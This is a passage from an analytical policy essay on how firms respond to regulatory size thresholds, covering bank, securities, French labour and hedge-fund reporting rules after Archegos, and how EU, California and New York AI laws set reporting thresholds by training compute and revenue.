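Without the rules, the marginal bank at the $10 billion threshold would have had about $11 billion in assets, so it had to shrink by about 9% to stay below it. In the model, the cost of the rules as a share of profit is roughly half the square of that percentage, or about 0.4% (½ × 0.09²). The full estimate is 0.41% of annual profit, plus another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Estimates from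 industry surveys were higher, at 1.8% and 9.9% of profit, but banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate.

The banks most likely did stay smaller. Splitting into subsidiaries would not have helped, because the Act counts the assets of the whole group, and falsifying a balance sheet would have been risky, because supervisors inspect banks' accounts. In separate research cited by Alvero and colleagues, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks near the thresholds reduced their lending. However, a study of quarter-end assets cannot rule out that banks sold securities just before the reporting date and bought them back afterwards.

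If a bank lends less to stay below a threshold, overall risk may not fall, because its borrowers can go to lenders outside the regulatory perimeter. Alvero and colleagues leave those lenders out of their model and acknowledge that a shift toward them could make the system more fragile.

Much smaller banks have faced a similar choice under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve lower-income areas. The act set broader tests for banks with more than $250 million of assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) takes the clustering of banks just below that line as a sign that they thought the extra regulation would cost them more than slower growth.

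### Listed companies that swapped shares for debt

Several American rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. The best known, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires managers to assess their company's safeguards against accounting errors and fraud, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a float below $75 million.

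Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared these companies with somewhat larger ones between June 2003 and December 2005. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC measured float only on the last trading day of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter the exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings, apparently to push down their share price on the day of measurement.

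These responses have very different effects on risk. A company that cancels an acquisition stays smaller. If insiders hold more of a company's shares, its float falls but the business doesn't change, and a share price pushed down for the test date can recover the next month.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studied three float thresholds using companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2018. It found bunching at each threshold while that threshold was in force and none in the comparison years. In the table, the marginal company is the one for which staying below the threshold cost as much as obeying the rules.

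| Float threshold | Main duties above it | Years of bunching studied | Marginal company's float without the rule | Cost to that company per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Audit of internal controls, earlier filing | 2003–2007 | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, newly listed companies | Fuller disclosure and audit of internal controls | 2012–2018 | $838 million | $713,000 |

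The companies just below the thresholds had more debt than those just above, and the difference was larger than in years without the rule. They paid out more to shareholders and borrowed to replace the money. At the $75 million threshold, bunching raised the marginal company's ratio of debt to assets by an estimated 10.8 percentage points. Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment, total assets or insiders' share of the company.

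These companies changed their regulatory classification by financing more of the same business with debt. A rule meant to protect investors gave some companies a reason to increase their leverage.

The two studies agree about payouts and well-timed bad news but disagree about investment and insider ownership. Gao and colleagues looked at the first years after the Act and used larger companies for comparison. Ewens and colleagues compared companies in a narrow range around each threshold, in years with and without the rule, which better separates the rule's effect from ordinary differences between small and large companies. But a narrow range contains few companies, so they could have missed a modest cut in investment.

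### French firms with 49 employees

At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) used tax returns from 1995 to 2007 and focused mostly on manufacturers. The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12% of firms with 49 employees reported the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

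In a later revision, they estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. Because French wages are slow to fall, the loss to the economy came to 3.4% of GDP, mostly from higher unemployment. The estimate assumes that the bunching reflects productive firms choosing not to grow.

But the employee numbers came from the employers. The drop was weaker in payroll records, and Garicano and colleagues attributed this to how those records estimate full-time staff. They also noted that the full-time figures left out almost a quarter of jobs.

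*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) avoids this problem by counting every job in the payroll records for 2002 to 2015, using the tax form's definition of size. The spike at 49 disappears when firms are counted this way.

They then compared each firm's declared number of employees with its true number. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms that left out exactly one employee were most common at a true size of 50, those that left out two were most common at 51, and so on. Some firms with more than 70 employees still declared 49.

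Errors in the payroll data could have blurred a real spike. But then some firms with 49 employees would appear in that data with 48, producing a matching peak in apparent over-reporting. Askenazy and colleagues found no such peak.

Firms also had more incentive to misreport their workforce on the tax form than in payroll records. The number of staff on the tax form generally had no effect on the tax bill, so a false figure carried almost no penalty. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, a shorter account of the research, that mistakes in payroll records could bring heavy fines. The legal definition of a firm's workforce was hard to calculate, so unions and employees often relied on the published tax figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared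 workforce passed 49, but did not jump when the actual workforce did.

Garicano and colleagues found that firms just below 50 employees were unusually productive, which still seems to suggest that they could have grown but chose not to. Misreporting would produce much the same pattern, however, because a firm that produces with 55 people and declares 49 looks more productive than it is. Some French firms may well have held back, but most of the spike seems to have been false reporting, and the estimate of 3.4% of GDP is probably much too high.

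### When should bunching be large?

The most obvious factor is the cost of crossing the threshold. Ewens and colleagues found the smallest response at the threshold that triggered only disclosure, where the marginal company was 8% above the line. At the threshold that triggered an audit, it was more than 25% above. Before 2012, the only benefit of staying below $700 million was 15 extra days to file reports, and companies did not bunch there.

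A duty only to report should therefore cause less bunching than a capital or audit rule, but it may still cause some. Under the formula for banks, a duty that costs a quarter as much still makes firms shrink half as much, because shrinking slightly sacrifices very little profit. Even a low cost can also be a large share of a small firm's earnings. For the marginal company at the $25 million threshold, fuller disclosure cost $26,000 a year, or 7.8% of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. At the $75 million threshold, the cost was higher but took only 1.3% of those earnings.

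Bunching also depends on how easily a firm can change the number that the rule measures. A company can lower its float by buying back shares, but an honest employer has to turn down work or leave a job unfilled to stay below a headcount threshold. Firms can also manage a figure measured on one known day more easily than an average over four quarters, which the Dodd-Frank stress tests used. So a large spike just below a threshold doesn't always mean that the rule is expensive. According to *The Costs of Firm Growth*, more bunching implies a heavier burden only if the quantities that the rules measure are equally hard to adjust.

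Enforcement affects which response firms choose. French employers risked little by misstating their workforce on a tax form but a lot by misstating it in payroll records, and the false numbers appeared on the tax form. A rule that relies on a firm's own count, as AI laws do when developers add up their training compute, needs an independent record to check that count against.

None of these studies covers fund advisers near $150 million, where registration and Form PF begin. Even clear bunching just below that threshold would not show that advisers were avoiding Form PF, because crossing it also brings registration and SEC inspections. The $1.5 billion threshold for quarterly filing would be a better test of whether advisers avoid reporting itself. I would not expect many advisers to actually limit their size to stay below either threshold, since an adviser that returns 9% of its clients'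 money also gives up roughly 9% of its management fees.

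## Has the perimeter been widened since 2021?

US regulators can now see swaps that none of them could see when Archegos defaulted, but that change had been scheduled before the default. Most of the proposals aimed at positions like Hwang's have failed. The SEC now proposes to let many fund managers stop filing Form PF.

### American swap reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to collect reports on swaps tied to single companies. The reporting requirement took effect on November 8, 2021, more than seven months after Archegos defaulted, but the SEC had set that date before the default.

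One side of each trade, normally the dealer, sends the details to a data repository that the SEC supervises. The report is due within 24 hours and identifies both parties. The repository must be able to calculate each client's total open position. Since February 2022 the public has been able to see individual trades, but not who made them.

These records are much like the European ones in which ESMA found Archegos, and they too include family offices.

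The records are still incomplete. Swaps on broad market indexes go to a separate system under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), so most of Archegos's bets on falling prices would have been recorded separately from its main bets on rising prices. Neither system covers shares that a client buys with borrowed money. SEC staff used the new data in 2023 to study a proposed rule, but it is unclear whether anyone routinely searches it for clients whose positions are growing as fast as Archegos's did.

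### The House bill on family offices

In July 2021 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Family Office Regulation Act, which would have limited the family office exemption to offices with no more than $750 million. It would also have denied the exemption to people with certain fraud findings or regulatory bars against them. A House committee approved the bill that summer, but it never became law, and the exemption remains as the SEC wrote it in 2011.

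Archegos had $1.6 billion in March 2020, so it would have been over the limit throughout its last year, and Hwang's record might also have disqualified it. But even without the exemption, Archegos might not have had to report its swaps. Form PF covers only registered advisers that run private funds, and a family can hold its money without using one.

### Faster disclosure of large stakes

In October 2023 the SEC shortened the deadlines for disclosing a stake above 5% in a listed company. Investors now have five business days to file Schedule 13D, instead of ten calendar days. Most institutions that file the shorter Schedule 13G must do so within 45 days of the end of a quarter, instead of the end of the year.

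Cash-settled derivatives, which pay out money and never deliver shares, still generally do not count toward the 5% threshold. In 2022 the SEC proposed counting some of them if the holder wanted to influence control of the company, but the proposal left out swaps like Archegos's, which the SEC planned to cover in a separate rule. The SEC issued guidance instead of adopting the proposal. Under the guidance, a derivative can count if it gives the holder voting power or a right to acquire the shares within 60 days, or if the holder uses it in a scheme to evade disclosure.

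The SEC also made clear that investors who file Schedule 13D must describe their swaps on the company's shares. This helps only when an investor already holds more than 5% of the shares. An investor with 4.9% of a company in shares and another 45% in ordinary cash-settled swaps still doesn't have to file Schedule 13D or 13G.

### Rule 10B-1 and the objections to it

The SEC proposed the separate rule, Rule 10B-1, in December 2021. Anyone with a large enough swap position would have had to disclose it publicly, under their own name, by the end of the next business day. The rule made no exception for family offices.

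| Type of swap | Size at which the duty would have begun |
|---|---|
| On one company's shares | $300 million, or 5% of that class of shares, whichever came first |
| Credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default | $150 million of net protection bought or sold, or $300 million in total |
| On other debt | $300 million |

The proposal also covered investors who split a position between shares and swaps. Once an investor's swaps alone passed $150 million, or 2.5% of the class, it would have to count any shares it owned toward the main threshold.

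Archegos would have reached these thresholds early. On July 1, 2020, almost nine months before the default, its exposure to each of ViacomCBS, Tencent Music, GSX and iQIYI was between $788 million and $1.6 billion. Those figures include shares as well as swaps, but the $300 million threshold would have applied to the combined total unless Archegos held very few swaps in a company. Every bank could then have seen how much exposure Archegos had to each company. The Discovery positions were below $100 million at that point and would have appeared later.

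Hedge fund and bank trade groups objected mainly to making positions public. They argued that rivals could copy a fund's positions or trade against them, and that dealers might charge more for swaps if everyone knew which hedges they would soon have to buy or sell. Investors who buy into a company to press for changes would also have had to reveal themselves sooner, and the price tends to rise once others know about the stake. The groups also pointed out that the SEC was about to receive reports of the underlying trades anyway.

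The fear of hostile trading looks more reasonable after what happened to Situational Awareness. But Archegos's banks needed the information as much as the SEC did, and a confidential report would have helped them only if the SEC had acted on it or warned them. The objection that the SEC already had the trades also fails because the banks could not see one another's reports.

The SEC reopened the proposal for comment in June 2023, adding an analysis by its staff, but never adopted it. On June 12, 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. To revive the idea, it would have to issue a new proposal.

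### Who would stop filing Form PF

Since December 2023, managers of large hedge funds have had to send the SEC a report within 72 hours of certain events, such as a fund losing 20% of its value over ten business days or failing to meet a margin call. This was an improvement on a form that arrives two months after the quarter ends. Situational Awareness lost 67% in July 2026, so it almost certainly had to file one of these reports.

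The SEC and the CFTC adopted further amendments in February 2024 that require more detail from existing filers. These have not taken effect because the agencies have postponed the original March 2025 deadline four times, most recently to July 1, 2027. The agencies acknowledge in *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) that regulators will not have the new information if "significant market events" happen before then. They issued the latest postponement on August 31, a month after Situational Awareness sold most of its public stocks to Citadel.

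The latest delay gives the agencies time to consider an April 2026 proposal, the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026). It would raise the filing threshold from $150 million in private funds to $1 billion, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers, who file quarterly, from $1.5 billion to $10 billion.

Mayer Brown's *SEC and CFTC Propose Sweeping Amendments to Form PF* (2026) gives the agencies' estimates of the effect:

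| Duty | Threshold now | Proposed threshold | Share of advisers covered | Share of assets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Form PF at all | $150 million in private funds | $1 billion | 70%, falling to 40% | 96%, falling to 94% |
| File as a large hedge fund adviser | $1.5 billion in hedge funds | $10 billion | 26%, falling to 9% | 92%, falling to 81% |

A hedge fund adviser with between $1.5 billion and $10 billion would file only the basic section of Form PF, once a year. According to Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), the adviser would no longer have to give detailed data on its largest funds or send the 72-hour reports.

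The agencies were still considering comments in September 2026 and do not appear to have adopted the proposal since. In November, the SEC adopted a separate rule that counts advisers with up to $1 billion as small entities, up from $25 million (Almazora, 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*). About two thirds of registered advisers now qualify, compared with about 3% before. The change doesn't excuse anyone from Form PF, but the SEC has to consider the burden on small entities when it writes new rules, so it may be harder to add new duties for these firms later.

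### The case for covering 90% of assets

The SEC's main argument for the higher thresholds is that Form PF would still cover more than 90% of the private fund assets that advisers report. Three industry groups support the change: the Managed Funds Association, the asset management group of the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, and the Investment Adviser Association. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises fund managers, considers the proposal well balanced and expects the agencies to adopt it largely unchanged.

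The estimates do show that many filers manage little money. The advisers who would stop filing altogether are 30% of the total but have only 2% of the assets. Hedge fund advisers who would stay in the large category are on average about 14 times the size of those who would leave it. Peirce (2026), the SEC commissioner who doubted that Archegos threatened the financial system, notes that the law's primary aim is to inform the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Thousands of forms from small private equity or property funds probably don't help the Council much.

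Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that an adviser with $9 billion is not small by any ordinary standard, that the 90% figure describes only today's market, and that coverage is sure to fall as more advisers end up between the old and new thresholds. SEC staff would review the thresholds about every five years, so the agency might not notice a mistake for that long.

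The prediction of falling coverage is the weakest part of this case. If the industry grows while the threshold stays at $1 billion, more advisers will cross it, and coverage could just as easily rise. Coverage would fall if most growth came from new or medium-sized firms, or if many advisers deliberately stayed below the threshold. Deliberately staying below it seems unlikely because advisers' fees depend on size.

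Better Markets is more convincing about modest-sized funds that make the same bets. It quotes a 2012 RAND study warning that many small and medium-sized funds with similar strategies can create a risk together. In August 2007, for example, several funds that picked stocks with similar computer models lost heavily within days, apparently because some had to sell shares that the others also held. A regulator that receives detailed data only from the largest managers could miss much of that overlap.

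### Does share of assets measure share of risk?

Asset size captures some dangers fairly well. Regulators worry a lot about hedge funds that borrow heavily against government bonds, and much of that borrowing is by very large managers who would still file every quarter. Archegos was dangerous for other reasons, which asset size captures poorly.

The 90% is a share of the assets that registered advisers report. Family offices do not report theirs, so leaving them out does not lower the figure, however much they borrow.

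Assets are also a poor measure of exposure through swaps. Shares a fund buys with a loan count as its assets, but shares its bank holds to hedge a swap do not, so two funds making the same bet could be on opposite sides of a threshold.

At the start of 2021, Archegos had $7.7 billion of capital, well under 1% of the assets of American hedge funds. Less than three months later, its banks lost more than $10 billion. If a registered manager with as much capital as Archegos had dropped out of quarterly reporting, the coverage figure would hardly have changed.

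Growth creates another problem because the test for large hedge fund advisers is backward-looking. According to Seward & Kissel's *2026 SKRC Compliance Calendar* (2026), an adviser files as a large one for a given quarter if it was above the threshold at the end of any month in the previous quarter.

If Archegos had been a registered hedge fund under the proposed $10 billion threshold, its size between July and September 2020 would have determined whether it had to file a report for the last quarter of that year. Its capital was $1.6 billion in March 2020 and $7.7 billion the following January, so it was probably below the threshold from July to September. Shares bought with loans would have added to its assets, but most of its bets on rising prices were swaps. If it was below the threshold, it would have filed only an annual report, due at the end of April 2021, about a month after it defaulted.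 Under the existing threshold, a quarterly report would have been due on March 1.

Situational Awareness provides a more recent test. HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, a profile built from the SEC's adviser data, shows $9.3 billion of gross assets in a Form ADV submitted on April 27, 2026, which is 7% below the proposed threshold. The profile doesn't date the valuation, which was probably made between the end of December and the filing.

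The fund then grew extremely fast, or had already begun to. It lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year, so each dollar invested in January must have been worth about $5.50 at the end of June (1.80 ÷ 0.33). The fund lost 65% over the third quarter as a whole and was then up 88.5% for the year, which implies a similar value of about $5.40 (1.885 ÷ 0.35).

If the $9.3 billion was the value at the end of 2025, and the fund had not been larger earlier that autumn, it would not have had to file a quarterly report for March 2026 under the proposed threshold. When it ran into trouble in July, its latest Form PF would have been an annual one for the previous December, when its investors' money was worth less than a fifth of what it was worth at the end of June. Its first quarterly report as a large adviser would have covered June 30 at the earliest and been due on August 29, a month after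 the sale to Citadel. The 72-hour reports would have been required in July only if the fund had passed $10 billion by the end of March.

This is one fund, and any threshold will have some fund just below it. It is unclear whether the SEC would have acted on a more recent report, and the lenders were repaid. But within a few months, the fund went from below the proposed threshold to a forced sale of most of its public stocks. The SEC's estimate of 81% coverage measures where the assets are now, and a five-year review is too slow to catch a fund that can grow fivefold in six months.

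The April proposal could also widen the perimeter in one respect. According to Mayer Brown, the agencies ask for comments on a separate section for private credit, including how to define a private credit fund and what it should disclose. They would still need to propose rules before these funds had anything new to report.

### Supervision through the prime brokers

Regulators can also act through the banks that supply the leverage. Most of these banks already have supervisors, who can ask the banks about a client without imposing new duties on the client.

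In a December 2021 letter, the Federal Reserve told banks to find out about a fund's concentrated positions and its dealings with other lenders. If a fund won't provide enough information, the Federal Reserve said, the bank should set more cautious terms or reconsider the relationship. It also warned against margin terms that do not adjust to risk, such as the fixed margin Credit Suisse had given Archegos.

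In July 2023, the Federal Reserve fined UBS $268.5 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined two Credit Suisse companies £87 million. Both fines were for Credit Suisse's handling of Archegos, not for UBS's own $774 million loss. UBS paid because it had taken over Credit Suisse the month before. The Swiss regulator imposed no fine but ordered UBS to limit its exposure to individual clients.

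The two fines came to about 7% of what Credit Suisse lost on Archegos. The prospect of fines that size would probably not have deterred a bank that ignored the risk of losing $5.5 billion, and most of the shareholders who paid them had not owned Credit Suisse when it made the mistakes. The orders to improve risk controls probably matter more, because supervisors can keep checking whether the bank obeys them.

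In December 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published guidelines on the risk that a trading client fails to pay. Under the guidelines, banks should investigate clients before taking them on and throughout the relationship, set margin according to risk, measure their exposure in several ways and report breached limits to senior managers. Almost every recommendation corresponds to something Credit Suisse had failed to do.

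These guidelines replaced a set from 1999, which the Committee had written after the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily leveraged hedge fund. In the earlier set, the Committee also told banks to understand their clients' leverage, so that advice was more than 20 years old when Archegos defaulted on Credit Suisse. The new guidelines depend on national supervisors to enforce them, and they set no maximum for a client's leverage.

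The Financial Stability Board's recommendations of July 2025 deal more directly with the information each bank lacks. The Board asked national authorities to share more data across borders and to consider a standard set of facts that leveraged funds would disclose privately to their lenders. It also listed stronger tools, including minimum margins, extra charges for concentrated positions and direct limits on leverage. Governments can choose which of these tools to use, if any.

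Private disclosure to lenders would avoid the public disclosure that helped defeat Rule 10B-1. But the information would come from the client, and Archegos lied when its banks asked for it. A standard form might make it easier to prosecute clients who lie and harder for them to tell each bank something different. The answers would be much more reliable if a regulator compared them with the swap reports that dealers already file.

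Supervisors now seem to be asking harder questions, though again after a loss. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*, citing the Financial Times, reported in September 2026 that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had asked global banks about their exposure to Jane Street, Citadel Securities and similar trading firms. The inquiries followed Jane Street's losses in July. The regulators wanted to know how much risk the banks were willing to take, how they controlled it and how much their exposure changed during the trading day. Neither central bank commented on the report.

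Most reporting can miss risk taken within the trading day. A trading firm can build up a large position in the morning and close it by the afternoon, so a bank that measures its exposure at the end of the day may never record the peak. Quarterly forms cannot show it. Only the bank financing the trades is likely to know in time to ask for more margin.

*Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve had also begun examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks value private-credit loans. The Fed asked about the banks' total exposure, risk management and the quality of the collateral. Like the banks' regular reports, the answers will cover only those banks' own loans.

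## Where do AI reporting rules draw their lines?

Form PF applies above a set value of assets, which is easy to measure and roughly tracks a fund's importance. Lawmakers who wanted reports from AI developers needed a similar measure. The European Union, California and New York all chose the amount of computing used to train a model, and the two states added a revenue test for their heavier duties.

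### Estimating training compute

The AI models that these laws cover contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to improve the model's predictions on text or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). A single Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week.

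For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

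Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 16.7 trillion tokens, the same model would reach it.

A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would perform 9 × 10^24 operations in three weeks. If they actually ran at 56% of top speed, the total would be just over 10^25.

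EU guidelines accept either method and allow an error of 30%. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer could honestly believe the model was below the threshold when it was above.

### Why compute?

A regulator can test a model's abilities only once it exists, but developers know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use, because they plan and reserve their chips in advance. Heim and Koessler, who made an early and detailed case for compute thresholds, also point to "scaling laws", the finding that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, including dangerous ones such as hacking.

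Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts most small firms. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100 hours at half the chip's peak speed, or more than $110 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Cloud companies that rent out chips could check a developer's reported compute against their own records, much as payroll records exposed the false headcounts of French firms.

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine, and basing safeguards on tests of those models. A compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Hooker (2024), whose paper they criticize, doubted that compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon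 be obsolete.

Heim and Koessler advised counting only the compute used in the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They acknowledged that improvements made after the main run could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The EU, California and New York did not follow their advice and count later training as well. That looks like the better choice now that developers rely much more on reinforcement learning after the main run, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

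### The American order of 2023

An executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set the first US reporting threshold for AI models. Companies had to tell the federal government about any current or planned training above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and what they found when they tested it for dangerous behavior. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters regardless of what they used them for.

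President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. California and New York later adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not its requirement to report computing clusters.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said it would normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, usually the developer, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

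The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins. The notice must give this estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. It can therefore arrive months before there is a model to examine, whereas Form PF describes positions that a fund held up to five months earlier.

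A provider can argue that its model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most advanced ones, but promising good safeguards is not enough. The provider has to supply the evidence and obey the rules while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

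The total depends on what a provider has to include. The guidelines draw the line like this:

| Included in training compute | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, even examples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that teaches this one, a technique called distillation |
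| | Experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learn |

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Its documentation duties cover only its changes, but if the original model posed a systemic risk, it must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the new version. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would be large enough to make a company a provider.

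### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law's text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of companies under common control, so moving the model into a small subsidiary would not avoid the revenue test.

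New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's definitions almost word for word. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

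| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | By the time of release |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Report an incident that puts lives in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
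| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large ones only | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days | Same |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large ones only | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| File a statement naming the company's main owners | Large ones only | No such duty | Every two years, or sooner after a major change |

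Both laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with building a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Critical safety incidents include harm of this kind, as well as theft of a model if someone is hurt as a result.

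The states and the EU can classify the same company differently. Suppose one company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and another uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt it. In the EU, the second company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model because it has used more than a third of the original training compute. In California it probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. California's law also gives much less detail about what to count. It mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so the same model could have different compute totals under the two sets of rules.

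### Who is outside by design

The revenue test exempts companies with lower revenue from the more demanding state duties. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model long before it had $500 million in sales. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but not explain how it manages catastrophic risk. It would also face little penalty for failing to publish or report, because California and New York impose civil fines for breaches of these duties only on large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

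Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure what the company's model can do. Congress similarly exempted family offices because the families needed no protection, a reason unrelated to how much the offices borrowed. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

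The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models. It excuses providers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk.

The rules exempt some research. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and a public research computing consortium called Empire AI. California has no exemption for universities, though few could afford enough computing to reach its threshold of 10^26 operations.

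A company that keeps a model for its own use is not necessarily exempt, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as being on the EU market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. California and New York directly require large developers to report on internal use.

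AI reporting rules largely exempt governments. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. California's law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's definition of a developer covers only nongovernmental organizations and individuals.

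### The position in December 2026

The EU's duties for providers of new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on August 24. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

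The 10^25 threshold remains in place despite pressure to raise it. The Commission can change it without a new act of the European Parliament, and *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

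In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, which postponed some rules for high-risk uses. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) says the main obligations for general-purpose models stayed generally the same, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to the notification duty. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

In the United States, it is uncertain whether the state laws will last. On December 11, 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding California's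 or New York's. Under California's law, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and both states can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if one is written.

California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered.

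### How many models are above each line?

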